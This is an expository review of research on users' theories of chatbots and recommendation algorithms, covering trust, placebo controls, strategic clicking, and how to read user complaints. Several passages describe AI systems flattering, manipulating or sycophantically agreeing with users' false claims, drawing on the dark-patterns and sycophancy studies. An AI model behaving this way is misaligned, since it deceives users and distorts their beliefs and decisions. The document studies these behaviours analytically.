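Users also pick up theories from the way other people present chatbots. Chen, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Presenting Large Language Models as Companions Affects What Mental Capacities People Attribute*, tested this in November 2024 with 470 American adults who had no special knowledge of AI. Some watched one of three videos, each less than five minutes long, and the rest watched nothing. One video presented language models as machines and explained how they generate text, another presented them as tools and covered what they are good for, and the third presented them as companions, describing them as social partners with intentions. Participants then rated, on a scale from 1 to 7, how much language models had each of 40 mental capacities.

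| Capacities | After the companion video | All other participants |
|---|---|---|
| Cognitive, such as remembering | 5.00 | 4.47 |
| Emotional, such as having intentions | 2.15 | 1.62 |
| Physiological, such as feeling tired | 1.14 | 1.12 |

A statistical analysis of which ratings went together produced the groups, which is why intentions count as emotional. The effect remained when the researchers left out five capacities that the companion video had mentioned, so people weren't only repeating what they had heard. But half a point is a modest change, and the average for emotional capacities was near the bottom of the scale even after the companion video. The machine and tool videos had no detectable effect on these ratings. But participants who watched the tool video trusted the models' output more than those who watched the companion video (4.77 against 4.31), so seeing a chatbot as more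 human doesn't always mean trusting it more.

Chen and colleagues repeated the experiment with 604 new participants in August 2025, using ten of the capacities, and the companion video had the same effect. Average ratings of cognitive capacities had fallen from 5.58 to 5.22, but ratings of emotional capacities had hardly changed. Greater familiarity with chatbots may explain the fall, but the researchers had also recruited the two samples slightly differently. Lin, by contrast, cites nationally representative research in which people increasingly saw AI as human-like.

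The second study also tested whether the videos changed what people did. Participants answered eight factual questions with the help of replies from a fictitious chatbot called Theta, some of which contradicted themselves. They gave the same answer as Theta about 75% of the time, whichever video they had watched. When a reply contradicted itself, agreement fell to 62% overall and to 57% among those who had watched the machine video. So a short video can change what people say about a chatbot's mind without much changing how they use its answers, at least for trivia questions answered right after watching.

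### Manipulative replies and who gets the blame

Theories about motives matter most when a chatbot's replies work against the user. Shi, Xiao and colleagues (2025), in *The Siren Song of LLMs*, studied chatbots' "dark patterns", manipulative or deceptive ways of steering people towards beliefs or actions they might otherwise avoid. The definition includes deliberate designs and accidental results of training. The researchers used earlier research and reports of real incidents to write 11 scenarios, such as a chatbot agreeing too readily or drawing out personal information. The 34 participants compared a manipulative reply with a neutral one in each scenario.

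Participants readily noticed replies that broke a strong social norm, such as false claims of authority or sexualized role-play. They also noticed apparent commercial bias, intrusive questions, overconfidence and agreement without reasons. They were more likely to miss flattery, politeness and long-windedness, which seemed like ordinary chatbot behaviour. They were especially likely to miss these when they were concentrating on a task, or when they relied on the chatbot and doubted their own judgment. Participants had a neutral reply for comparison, so people probably notice less in everyday use, where they see only one reply.

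People who noticed a pattern didn't always object to it. Most participants resisted replies they considered deceptive or contrary to what they wanted, but a smaller group accepted or even preferred some of these replies because they found them comforting, convenient or entertaining. Other experiments have also found that users can like sycophantic answers. A count of complaints would miss people who accepted such replies, as well as those who mistook flattery for politeness.

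Some participants blamed the company and its developers, others blamed the model or its users, and many said responsibility was shared or unclear. These answers may partly reflect their folk theories, since someone who sees the chatbot as an agent can blame it, while someone who sees it as a tool has to blame whoever made or used it. Shi and colleagues wrote the scenarios themselves, so the study can't show who was right.

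Finding the cause of a chatbot's behavior wouldn't settle who is to blame for it. If flattery is a by-product of training on people's ratings, a user who says "they designed it to flatter me" may be wrong about the intention but still have good reason to hold the company responsible, because the company chose what the training rewarded.

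## How theories change trust and behaviour

### From a theory to an expectation

People use their theory of a system to guess what it will do next and decide how far to rely on it. Their trust is calibrated if it is high where the system is reliable and low where it is not. Suppose a chatbot gets 95% of a woman's spelling questions right but only 60% of her questions about bus times. Her trust is calibrated if she is about 95% sure of its spelling answers and 60% sure of its bus times. If she is 80% sure of both, she will double-check spellings that were right and rely on bus times that are wrong. More trust is therefore not always better, although many experiments measure only whether trust went up.

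A theory creates expectations, and trust tends to fall when the system doesn't meet them. Researchers call this mismatch an expectation violation. Someone who believes that a feed shows the newest posts first expects a friend's post from five minutes ago to be at the top. If she finds a day-old post there instead, she may decide that the feed is broken or that the company has changed it without telling her. A user who thinks the feed shows whatever is popular could see the same post and notice nothing wrong.

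In February 2016, Twitter users heard rumours that the company would replace its newest-first timeline with one ordered by an algorithm, and many protested under the hashtag #RIPTwitter. *Algorithms ruin everything* (DeVito, Gergle and Birnholtz, 2017) analysed more than 100,000 of these tweets. The resistance was largely about violated expectations, and people with more detailed theories of the algorithm had more specific complaints. The paper connects such backlashes to inaccurate understandings of algorithms and to mismatches between what designers and users want. Explaining the algorithm might correct a misunderstanding, but it won't help someone who follows live football on Twitter, understands the new ranking and still wants the latest post first.

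The protest began before most users could have seen the new timeline, so the protesters were reacting to a prediction about it. The tweets can't show how many users objected, because people who liked the plan or didn't care had little reason to use a hashtag about Twitter's death.

### How much explanation helps

Explaining a surprising result can give people a better theory of the system, but it can also give them more to object to. The Living Library recounts how the Stanford professor Clifford Nass adjusted his students' marks because some teaching assistants graded more harshly than others. When students complained, he emailed the class a full explanation of his algorithm and received more complaints, some of them angrier. WARC reports that René Kizilcec, who went on to study the problem, was a student in the class.

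Kizilcec's *How Much Information?* (2016) reports an experiment with 103 students in an online course who graded each other's essays. A program adjusted the grades to account for harsh and lenient graders. Some students saw only their final grade, and others also read a paragraph about how the program worked. A third group got the paragraph, their peers' individual grades and the adjustments used to calculate the final grade.

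Students who received a lower grade than they expected trusted the system less if they saw only the result. The explanatory paragraph prevented this loss of trust, but adding the individual grades and adjustments lowered trust again. The amount of explanation made no difference to the trust of students who received the grade they expected.

The individual grades may have given disappointed students something specific to dispute. A student who expected 85 and received 78 might accept that a program had corrected for harsh graders, until she saw that one peer had given her 60. The trust questions also covered fairness and whether peers could grade fairly, so the full explanation may have lowered trust in the graders more than in the program. The experiment was also rather small, with about 34 students per version, only some of whom were disappointed.

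Springer and Whittaker (2018), in *I had a solid theory before but it's falling apart*, found that an explanation could also make people who had no complaint about a system think less of it. They tested the E-meter, a program that rates how positive or negative a piece of writing is by adding up scores for individual words, ignoring their context. Its ratings differed from the writer's own by an average of about 16 points out of 100.

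In the larger of their two studies, 41 people each wrote at least 100 words about an emotional experience. Some saw only a dial showing the meter's overall rating. Others also saw the words that had affected it, highlighted in green for positive and in orange or red for negative. Participants then rated their own text and reported how the meter had rated it. The difference between the two ratings measured expectation violation. Springer and Whittaker's regression implies the following average ratings of the meter's accuracy, where higher numbers mean more accurate.

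| Gap between the participant's rating and the meter's | Dial only | Dial and highlighted words |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 7.0 | 5.6 |
| 1 | 5.3 | 4.9 |
| 2 | 3.5 | 4.2 |
| 3 | 1.8 | 3.5 |

Highlighting lowered people's opinion of the meter when the gap was below about 1.3 points and raised it when the gap was larger. People who saw a wrong rating without highlighting had to guess the cause, and two of them suspected that the meter was measuring how fast they typed. Highlighting gave people a more forgivable explanation. In the smaller study, with 12 students, one student who had called the meter untrustworthy saw the highlighted words and reasoned that the program had rated a friend's arrest too favourably because the text contained "my best friend".

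Participants who agreed with the overall rating found faults they would otherwise have missed. One complained that the program couldn't understand context. The paper's title comes from a student who had assumed that the meter compared the numbers of positive and negative words. He or she gave up this theory when the highlights didn't seem to fit it. The theory was roughly right, since the program did score single words, but it left out that some words counted for more than others. So even an accurate explanation can make people abandon a fairly good theory if it shows details the theory doesn't cover.

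Participants' lower ratings may have been an improvement, although Springer and Whittaker treat them as a drawback of transparency. One participant noticed that the program had counted "thrilled" as very positive in "I was not thrilled". A program that makes this mistake can still rate the whole text correctly if other words compensate, but it is likely to fail on another text. Anyone who has seen the mistake therefore has a good reason to trust the program less. The study can't show whether trust became better calibrated. To test that, researchers would have to ask the same people about many texts and check whether they were more confident when the program was right.

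In *Progressive Disclosure*, a companion paper, 100 people tried both versions of the meter. They expected the highlighted version to perform better but changed their minds after using it. Springer and Whittaker recommend starting with simple feedback that hides possible errors, and offering details once people have a working theory. This might stop newcomers from giving up over a trivial mistake, but people who never ask for the details would go on trusting the program partly because they hadn't seen its errors.

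### Controls that do nothing

If trust depends on what people believe about a system, a company could raise it without improving the system. In *The Illusion of Control* (2018), Kristen Vaccaro and colleagues found that people were more satisfied with a feed when it had a control, even if the control didn't work. Their slider supposedly adjusted how popular the posts were, but in one version it only shuffled them. When the posts didn't match the setting, users often blamed themselves, so they kept believing the slider worked.

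Later work found a much smaller effect. Hsu, Koshy and colleagues (2025), in *Placebo Effect of Control Settings in Feeds Are Not Always Strong*, had 762 American adults browse a Twitter feed for a minute with either no control, a working popularity slider, a sham slider that showed random posts, or a button that only swapped the first two threads. The 2018 study had reported a gain of about one point on a seven-point scale, but here the largest difference between any two groups was about 0.13 points, which could have been due to chance. Follow-up experiments with Twitter users also found little difference.

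Only 28% of the people with a sham slider used it. For those who did, the estimated chance of feeling in control rose from 8% to 12%, and satisfaction also rose slightly. The swap button made no clear difference, so the pleasure of clicking something probably wasn't the cause. Hsu and colleagues think the sliders worked because people expected them to improve the feed. This is plausible, but the researchers deliberately didn't ask about expectations, since asking can change them. Participants also chose whether to use the slider, so users may have differed from non-users in ways the analysis missed.

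Hsu and colleagues also suggest why the effect was larger in 2018. The original feed showed only ten posts at a time, so moving even a sham slider gave people something new to read. In the newer experiment, people could get more posts by scrolling. If this is right, some of the satisfaction in the first study came from a real benefit, the new posts.

Sometimes a description is enough to change how people see a system. *The Placebo Effect of Artificial Intelligence in Human-Computer Interaction* (2022) reviews 27 publications and concludes that describing a nonexistent function can work as a placebo. Hsu and colleagues cite experiments in which people felt more immersed in a game because they believed an AI was adjusting its difficulty. They also cite one in which people judged an emotion meter to be accurate though its readings were random. Around 2014, the dating site OkCupid showed some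 users high compatibility scores regardless of the true ones. People who saw a high score were almost twice as likely to start a conversation and keep it going as people who saw a low one.

Unearned trust matters more when people act on it. Hsu and colleagues note that Facebook once offered a setting that appeared to restrict data to "Friends Only", while Facebook kept sharing it with outside apps those friends used. This led to a lawsuit and a $5 billion settlement. A user who trusted the setting could have posted things she would otherwise have kept to herself.

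### When knowing more raises or lowers trust

People trust a system more when an accurate theory makes a surprising result look like a limited mistake or the effect of a reasonable rule. The E-meter's highlighting helped people who disagreed with its rating see the mistake as limited, and Kizilcec's paragraph helped students with disappointing grades see the rule behind them as reasonable. Many Facebook users in the FeedVis study also came to accept the filter after seeing what it hid.

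The same theory can lower trust in people who were satisfied because they didn't know how the system worked. They may discover a weakness, as the E-meter's users did, or an aim they don't share. Someone who learns that a feed weights replies heavily may predict it better and therefore stop relying on it to choose her news. A company that judges explanations by whether they raise trust would count this as a failure.

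False theories produce unearned trust mainly when people can't easily check the results. Users can't tell from a minute of browsing whether a slider has sorted posts by popularity, and a stranger's compatibility score is even harder to verify. Experts may not do much better. In *From Opacity to Transparency*, a study of AI-scored interviews, human evaluators discounted their own judgment in favour of the AI's scores, although the scores didn't distinguish honest from deceptive behaviour. False theories can also cause unearned distrust, for example when someone gives up a useful app because she wrongly thinks it is recording her through her phone's microphone.

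This could be tested with the "why am I seeing this" notes on recommended posts, which should help users most when they find a post puzzling. A user who reads "because you follow Ana" can check whether she follows Ana, but not whether that was the deciding reason or how often the same reason leads to posts she dislikes. The 2025 survey by Oeldorf-Hirsch and colleagues covered people's experiences with these notes, which is not enough to tell whether anyone's trust became better calibrated.

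A small study suggests that people benefit from seeing what their choices do. Goyal, Choi and Chandrasekharan (2025), in *Pilot*, built a tool for the social network Bluesky that turns a user's actions into explicit preferences, ranks posts by fixed rules and lets the user inspect the outcome. Ten people compared three versions, each with more controls than the last. The extra controls didn't necessarily make the tool feel like more work. People's ability to check a result and fix it mattered more. Ten people are too few to establish how most users would react, but the finding fits the placebo experiments, in which people had no practical way to check what the slider had done.

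### Clicking with the feed in mind

Theories also change what people do, including the clicks a feed learns from. Li and colleagues found that their Chinese interviewees often skipped a post quickly, or clicked on one deliberately, to influence later recommendations. They call this "intentional implicit feedback". A platform normally treats skips and clicks as spontaneous signs of interest, but these users meant them as instructions. In the paper's example, a design student whose feed has become repetitive skips videos she would normally enjoy, hoping to get something different.

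Cen, Ilyas and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Strategization in Recommendation*, describe the difference between spontaneous and strategic users with a simple model. Let z be the item a platform recommends, b the user's reaction to it, and U(b, z) the enjoyment the user gets. A naive user picks the reaction that is best right now:

choose b to maximize U(b, z)

A strategic user considers the next T recommendations together:

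choose reactions to maximize the expected value of U(b₁, z₁) + … + U(b_T, z_T)

A user's theory of the algorithm determines how she expects her reactions to affect later items. Suppose watching a cat video would give her 3 units of enjoyment. She believes that if she watches it, her next ten videos will all be about cats and give her 1 unit each, for a total of 13. If she skips it, she expects ten varied videos worth 2 units each, for a total of 20. She therefore skips a video she would have liked. If her theory is wrong and the feed would have stayed varied, watching would have given her 23 units, 3 more than she got by skipping.

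To test whether people behave like this, Cen and colleagues built a music player and analysed the behaviour of 657 people. Participants listened for two five-minute sessions and could like, dislike, skip or restart each song. The player chose the songs at random, so nobody's behaviour could affect what they heard next. Before the second session, the researchers told one group that the algorithm would now give more weight to likes and dislikes. They told another that it would give more weight to listening time, and gave a third group no such information.

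The first group liked or disliked an average of 11.7 songs and the second group 6.4, with the third roughly halfway between. People in the first group may have done what the instructions seemed to suggest. But the second group's instructions didn't mention likes, and its members still used them less than the third group did. They seem to have concluded that likes had become less useful.

The researchers also varied whether people had a reason to plan ahead. Half of the participants expected personal recommendations at the end, and the rest believed the study was about the general population's musical tastes. Those who expected recommendations gave 3.6 more likes and dislikes and skipped three more songs within the first five seconds. They also spent less time on each song, which suggests that they gave up some listening pleasure to teach the algorithm more. People over 35 also changed their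 behaviour when they expected recommendations.

The experiment shows that people's beliefs about an algorithm affect how often they press "like". It doesn't show that the extra likes were insincere, and a listener who rates more songs may be giving the platform better information. The evidence of misleading clicks comes from the survey that followed. One participant pressed "like" on a Blink-182 song they hated to get more punk. Another sometimes withheld likes from songs they enjoyed so that their feed wouldn't fill with similar ones. Others browsed privately or kept several accounts to stop a single click from affecting their recommendations.

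About 47% of the answers described strategic behaviour on real platforms. This figure is rough, because the researchers had ChatGPT classify the answers ten times and the results varied considerably. The researchers also told participants in the lab how the algorithm learned, whereas users of real platforms have to rely on their own theories. Popowski and colleagues found that people predict only fairly recognizable ranking rules well, so many users are probably adapting their clicks to an algorithm that doesn't work the way they think.

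### Acting together

People who click strategically usually want to improve their own feeds, but some want to change what other people see. *Let's Influence Algorithms Together* followed 43 leading members of 12 Chinese fan clubs from 2021 to 2023. The clubs try to make pop stars more visible, partly because they believe brands look at engagement figures when choosing whom to sponsor. The organizers collect instructions from rival clubs, test them and turn the ones that seem to work into tutorials for their members.

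On Weibo, a Chinese social network, the ranking of comments depends on a score called "heat", whose formula the company doesn't publish. Fan club organizers inferred that likes and replies count toward it, so fans pile replies under comments that praise their idol. The organizers also believe that Weibo may mistake these replies for bot activity and push the comments down unless the fans have a paid membership and a "die-hard fan" badge, which requires interacting with an account on at least five of the past 30 days. Clubs for Chinese celebrities are often too large to supervise, so their organizers tell everyone to avoid the tactic. The smaller clubs for Korean pop stars let qualified members use it.

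Fans with the same theory can also act in opposite ways. According to one organizer, YouTube counts at most three to five plays of a video per user per day. Chinese fans often exceed that limit, so their clubs advise them to log out. International fans watch less often, and their clubs advise them to stay logged in so that every play counts.

The clubs' tests are no more rigorous than those of individual users. After a tip from a fan who worked for Weibo's parent company, one organizer told her followers in a new tutorial to concentrate on the top posts in a topic. The topic trended for about two hours, and she took this as proof that the tutorial worked. She had no comparable topic where fans had followed the old tutorial, so she couldn't know whether this one would have trended anyway.

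Even so, the clubs are large enough for their theories to matter. The organizers estimate that about 10% of a club's followers join in simple daily tasks, which would be 50,000 people in a club with 500,000 followers. Platforms have changed their rules in response. Weibo moved entertainment to a separate trending list in December 2020, and in 2023 the South Korean music service Melon stopped counting muted plays, which fans had used to push songs up the charts. Two of the researchers weren't neutral observers, because they joined in the liking and commenting for an hour or two every weekday, and organizers sometimes adopted the researchers' suggestions.

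Users can also coordinate their clicks for less selfish reasons. In *Can Users Fix Algorithms?*, Fedorova, Kitch and Podimata (2026) surveyed 100 people, 32 of whom said they had deliberately interacted with content, or avoided it, to influence other people's feeds. In some campaigns, users engage with creators whose work they believe an algorithm suppresses. Fedorova and colleagues used game theory, the mathematics of strategic choices, to work out when such a campaign would succeed.

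Their model concerns platforms that predict one person's taste from the behaviour of others. These platforms compress everyone's ratings into a few broad patterns and may lose the weaker ones. In an invented example, 90 readers rate a popular book 1 and a niche book 0, while ten readers do the reverse. The strength of each pattern, called its singular value, is the square root of the number of readers who share it, or about 9.5 for the majority and 3.2 for the minority. If the platform discards any pattern weaker than 3.5, it loses the ten readers' preference and recommends the popular book to everyone.

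Suppose that 45 of the majority rate the niche book 0.5 to help the others. The two strengths become about 9.8 and 3.8, so the platform keeps both patterns and recommends the niche book to the ten readers who want it. The 45 helpers still get the popular book, because they rated it higher. If they had rated the niche book above 1, the platform would have recommended it to them as well. A campaign can also have too many participants. If all 90 in the majority rated the niche book 0.5, the second pattern would weaken to about 2.8, because liking both books would then be part of the majority's taste.

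Fedorova and colleagues also tested the idea on data from Goodreads, a website where people record the books they read. They trained a small language model to recommend young-adult books, and it mostly recommended popular ones to readers with unusual tastes. They then altered the data as if 80% of the readers who mainly chose popular books had added a niche title to their shelves. This significantly improved recommendations for the readers it was meant to help and hardly changed the model's overall accuracy. But fan clubs say they can mobilize only 10% of their followers for simple tasks, so the simulation shows what a very successful campaign could achieve.

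In the model, an effective campaign benefits a platform that wants more engagement, because participants interact with content they would otherwise have ignored. A protest against a ranking algorithm can therefore raise the figures the company uses to measure success.

### What clicks can reveal

Economists infer people's preferences from their choices, an approach called revealed preference. Feeds depend on a similar inference when they treat a like as a sign that someone enjoyed a post. This inference is weaker when people use likes to influence the algorithm, because the like then depends on the user's theory of the algorithm as well as on the post.

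In another invented example, a platform shows 100 people a cat video and a travel video. Sixty enjoy the cat video and 50 enjoy the travel video. All 50 who enjoy the travel video press like, but 20 of the 60 who enjoy the cat video don't, because they fear a like would fill their feeds with cats. The cat video gets only 40 likes, so the platform underestimates its appeal by 20 percentage points and wrongly ranks it below the travel video.

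In general, if q is the share of viewers who enjoy a video and w is the share of these who withhold their like, then:

observed share of likes = q(1 − w)

The platform sees only the result, which can come from very different audiences.

| Viewers out of 100 who enjoy the video | Share of them who withhold a like | Likes |
|---|---|---|
| 40 | None | 40 |
| 60 | One third | 40 |
| 80 | Half | 40 |

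More data of the same kind wouldn't help. With a million viewers instead of 100, the platform would measure the 40% more precisely but still couldn't tell which row was true. The error could also spread to people who never withhold anything, because the platform predicts what they will like from the behaviour of similar users.

Insincere likes can hide the problem. Suppose 20 of the 40 people who didn't enjoy the cat video like it anyway, perhaps because they want more videos by the same creator. The total returns to 60, which matches the number of people who enjoyed the video, but 20 of the likes come from people who didn't enjoy it, and 20 people who did enjoy it haven't clicked like.

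Whether a withheld like misleads the platform depends on what its engineers think a like means. The 20 cat lovers enjoyed the video but withheld their likes because they didn't want a feed full of cats. Their missing likes are misleading as a measure of enjoyment but accurate as an answer to "Do you want many more of these?", provided that a like would have filled their feeds as they expected. If the platform limits how many videos it shows on one topic, they have given up cat videos they wanted to avoid a problem that the limit would have prevented anyway.

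Clicks still contain information about preferences. Most people probably don't press "like" on posts at random, and 28% of the answers in the survey by Cen and colleagues described no strategic behaviour. But anyone who claims that clicks reveal what users want needs evidence about what those users think their clicks do. Viewing time has the same problem, since some participants said they left unwanted posts quickly so that the algorithm wouldn't count a pause as interest.

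Users' behaviour is hardest to interpret when a company compares two algorithms. Cen and colleagues note that people may press "like" more often under a new algorithm because they prefer its recommendations, or because they dislike them and are trying to change them. An A/B test that counts only likes would favour the new algorithm in both cases. To tell the two cases apart, the company could ask a random sample of users in each group how satisfied they were with the recommendations.

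## What a user report can and cannot reveal

Complaints are easier to interpret than clicks in one respect, because users can say what they object to. But each user knows only what appeared on their own screen, and a company that receives thousands of complaints still has to work out whether anything is wrong. The complaints can help if they are more frequent when something is wrong, even if users' theories about the cause are mistaken.

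### Complaints as an alarm

Suppose that a company counts complaints every week and investigates when they surge. How much a surge tells the company depends on three numbers:

- **Hit rate:** the share of faulty weeks in which complaints surge.
- **False alarm rate:** the share of sound weeks in which they surge anyway, perhaps because of a news story.
- **Base rate:** the share of all weeks in which there is a fault.

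In an invented example, the system is faulty in one week out of 100. Complaints surge in 80% of faulty weeks and 10% of sound ones. Over 1,000 weeks, the company can expect these results:

| | Surge | No surge | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faulty weeks | 8 | 2 | 10 |
| Sound weeks | 99 | 891 | 990 |
| Total | 107 | 893 | 1,000 |

Only 8 of the 107 surges, or about 7.5%, come from a fault. The alarm catches most faults, but sound weeks are so common that they produce most of the surges. Bayes' rule gives the same answer for any hit rate h, false alarm rate f and base rate b:

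probability of a fault, given a surge = hb / (hb + f(1 − b))

A surge still makes a fault more than seven times as likely as in an average week, which justifies a quick check. If the company could cut false alarms to 1% of weeks without a fault, the probability that a surge means a fault would rise to 45%. That probability also depends on how common faults are. If one new release in five has a fault, a surge in the week after a release means a fault 67% of the time.

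In a quiet week, the probability of a fault falls to 2 in 893, or about 0.2%, but only for the kinds of fault that make people complain.

### Adding up complaints

Some people complain every week, so a company has to look for unusually high totals. Suppose a platform with a million users averages 2,000 complaints a week when nothing is wrong. If users decide independently whether to complain, the weekly total follows a Poisson distribution. Its standard deviation, a measure of how far totals typically fall from the average, is the square root of the average, or about 45. A fault that adds 500 complaints would push the total about 11 standard deviations above the average, which would practically never happen by chance.

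But users read the same news and each other's posts. If publicity makes the weekly total vary with a standard deviation of 20%, or 400 complaints, the combined standard deviation is √(2,000 + 400²), or about 402. The same 500 extra complaints are then only 1.2 standard deviations above normal. If the weekly totals follow a bell curve, about one week in nine would bring at least that many complaints even when nothing was wrong with the system.

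Having more users wouldn't solve this, because pooling reports averages out people's separate reasons for complaining but not a reason they share. With ten million users and ten times as many complaints, the fault would add 5,000 complaints, but a 20% swing caused by a shared reason would also grow, to 4,000.

The company can detect the increase more easily if it knows which users to check. Suppose all 500 extra complaints come from 20,000 users who received a new version. Complaints from this group would rise from the usual 40 a week to 540.

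| Complaints counted | Usual weekly total | Standard deviation | Size of the extra 500 |
|---|---|---|---|
| All users, acting independently | 2,000 | 45 | 11 standard deviations |
| All users, with 20% swings | 2,000 | 402 | 1.2 standard deviations |
| The 20,000 users, with 20% swings | 40 | 10 | 49 standard deviations |

This works because the fault is concentrated in a group the company can identify. If the fault affected everyone equally, the group would send only ten of the extra complaints, about one standard deviation. And if the company searched thousands of groups for surges, it would find some by chance.

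Real faults can also overlap. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* explains that three changes affected different groups at different times, and together looked like a broad, inconsistent decline.

### Who complains

The number of complaints depends on how often a fault occurs and on how readily people report it. The same is true of fallen trees reported to a city government. If residents report 50 in one district and 10 in another, the second district may have fewer fallen trees or fewer residents who contact the city.

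*Quantifying Spatial Under-reporting Disparities in Resident Crowdsourcing* (Liu, Bhandaram and Garg, 2022) uses duplicate reports to separate how often problems occur from how readily residents report them. Once a first report had established that a problem existed, the researchers counted further reports of it until the city responded or a fixed period ended. In an invented example, ten fallen trees in one district receive 50 further reports over a combined 100 days. That is 0.5 reports per tree per day, which implies an average wait of two days before anyone reports a fallen tree. If ten trees in another district receive ten further reports over a combined 100 days, the implied wait is ten days.

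In New York, residents of downtown Manhattan reported problems about three times as quickly as residents of Queens, even after the researchers accounted for the type of problem. People reported problems faster where incomes were higher and more people had degrees. A platform could use the same method for a broken button or a widely shared post. The method would be harder to use for ranking, because everyone has a different feed, and two people who complain about "too many arguments" may not have the same problem.

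People also report some problems more readily than others. Internet Matters' *Understanding & improving how children report online harm* (2025) surveyed 1,000 British children aged 9 to 17. Of the 71% who had experienced harm online, 36% had reported it to a platform. The reporting rate was 59% for sexual abuse or harassment by other children, but 18% for unrealistic or altered images of bodies. At those rates, 100 children reporting sexual abuse or harassment would represent about 170 who had experienced it, while 100 reporting altered images would represent about 560 who had seen them.

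Vulnerable children, such as those receiving support for special educational needs, were more likely to have reported harm than other children (54% against 33%). If a platform lost some of its vulnerable users, reports could therefore fall without the platform becoming safer. About four in ten children also agreed that platforms respond slowly or not at all, and someone who believes this has little reason to report anything.

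Many people who see harmful content move on. The Lisbon Council's *Children aged 11-17 Response to Exposure to Harmful Content* uses data from Ofcom, the UK communications regulator, to show that 47% of children ignored harmful content or scrolled past it. Platforms may record a quick scroll, but they can't tell from it whether the child was upset or bored.

### Imitation and tactical reports

Publicity can change what people report as well as how often they report it. *The Effect of Television and Print News Stories on the Nocebo Responding* (MacKrill, Gamble and Petrie, 2020) examines adverse reaction reports after New Zealand switched 45,000 patients to a different generic version of an antidepressant. The national monitoring centre received an average of six reports a month before any media coverage, and 79 a month during the four months in which television news covered patients' complaints.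 Reports of suicidal thoughts, which the programmes had mentioned, rose from 0.4 a month to 24.

The monthly totals also varied far more than they would if the reports were independent. A Poisson distribution with an average of 79 reports a month has a standard deviation of about 9, but the actual standard deviation was 60.

MacKrill and colleagues attribute the increase to the nocebo effect, in which people who expect a medicine to harm them notice or develop symptoms. This fits the timing and the medicines authority's statement that the drugs were pharmaceutically identical. But the researchers cite estimates that fewer than 10% of adverse reactions normally reach such databases, so some viewers may already have had the symptoms and learned from television that they could report them. The number of reports can't distinguish between these explanations. Reports of some symptoms that the programmes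 hadn't mentioned, such as dizziness, also became more common.

After a viral post claims that a chatbot has become lazy, users may look for short answers and blame the model for ones they would have ignored the week before. A hundred complaints with the same wording may contain little more evidence than the post they copied. Organized campaigns have the same effect on a larger scale. *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles* (2026) analysed posts from the campaign to keep GPT-4o and classed about 11% of them as concerning collective action.

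Some people use reports to get something they want. *Cleaning Up the Streets* (2023) cites research on gamers who flagged teammates they blamed for losing, and on Chinese fans who coordinated mass reports of posts that criticized their idols. *Reporting, Reviewing, and Responding to Harassment on Twitter* (2015) describes "false flaggers", who accuse an account of harassment to silence it. An exaggerated report, however, may still have a genuine fault behind it. *Collective Obfuscation and Crowdsourcing* (2022) notes that people may overstate how urgent their case is if they know the platform handles urgent cases first.

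But reports of visible rule-breaking can be quite accurate. On Yahoo Answers, human inspectors checked users' reports, and *The Social World of Content Abusers in Community Question Answering* (2015) concluded that reported content very likely broke the rules. Part of its evidence is that users who filed more reports also had more of them upheld. This evidence is weaker than it seems, because the pattern would also appear if inspectors upheld only half of each user's reports. Still, an inspector can read a reported post and compare it with a rule, but has much less to check in a complaint that "the algorithm hates me."

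### What one user cannot see

Users don't see the posts a feed leaves out. Without a full list to compare with the feed, such as the one FeedVis provided, they can miss even a large change.

*Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization via Exposure to Antidemocratic Attitudes* (Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues, 2024) used a browser extension to reorder the X feeds of 1,256 Americans for a week. For some participants, the extension moved posts that expressed hostility to the other party or antidemocratic attitudes far down the feed, reducing exposure to them by 91%. For others, it added these posts. Control groups kept their original feeds.

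After the experiment, 74.2% of all participants said they had noticed no effect, and others guessed at changes the researchers hadn't made. That figure overstates how many people missed a real change, because it includes the control groups, who had no change to notice. Comparing the groups revealed effects that the participants' guesses had not. People who saw fewer hostile posts felt about two degrees warmer towards the other party on a 100-degree scale, and those who saw more felt about 2.5 degrees colder. Anger ratings in surveys within the feed moved by about five points out of 100 in each direction.

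Nobody could reliably detect a two-degree change in their own feelings during an election campaign, when many other things might also be making them angry. The experiment could detect it because it compared each treated group with a control group over the same week.

### Which faults people notice

Whether complaints rise with a fault depends largely on what the fault feels like to users.

| Type of fault | Invented example | Complaints as the fault grows |
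|---|---|---|
| Unpleasant and visible | A chatbot forgets what the user has just said. | Usually rise |
| Pleasant but harmful | It praises a bad business plan. | May fall |
| Slow drift | It becomes slightly more agreeable every month. | Hardly change from week to week |
| Visible only across many users | It suggests lower salaries to women than to equally qualified men. | May stay near zero |

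Complaints are most useful for detecting faults that are unpleasant and visible. Such a fault can come from a wrong prediction or a bug, so on its own it is weak evidence of the system's objective.

**Pleasant but harmful faults** can reverse the alarm. Suppose that users make a false claim in 100,000 conversations, and the chatbot either corrects them or wrongly agrees. One in 100 users complains about being corrected. Only one in 1,000 complains about wrong agreement, because few people discover the mistake. These rates are invented, but they show what happens as the chatbot becomes more sycophantic:

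| Share of false claims it agrees with | Complaints about corrections | Complaints about wrong agreement | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 900 | 10 | 910 |
| 50% | 500 | 50 | 550 |
| 90% | 100 | 90 | 190 |

As the fault grows, total complaints fall by almost four-fifths, from 910 to 190. A company that then fixed the fault would see complaints rise back to 910 and might conclude that it had made the chatbot worse. Reading the complaints would help, because those about wrong agreement increase as the fault grows, but they are easy to miss while most of the others are about corrections.

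Naveed and Fain (2026), in *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*, found some evidence that accuracy and approval conflict. They gave the same model different instructions and had about 400 people discuss policies with it or get its feedback on emails. In a separate test, when challenged on factual questions, the version told to put accuracy first answered correctly 81.9% of the time, compared with 59.6% for the version with no special instructions and 8.7% for the most sycophantic one. Yet participants rated the accurate version as less respectful and less satisfying than the others. They didn't rate the sycophantic versions significantly higher than the ordinary one. The study measured accuracy and approval on different tasks, so it doesn't show that people gave low ratings to the replies that corrected them.

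Ratings from real conversations show a similar pattern. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) found that conversations in which the chatbot Claude might distort users' beliefs or take over their personal decisions received a higher share of thumbs-up ratings than average. The share was well below average when users had acted on Claude's advice in ways that clashed with their own values, and many of those users had said they regretted it. But users who appeared to have adopted a false belief still gave more favourable ratings than average, perhaps because they didn't know it was false.

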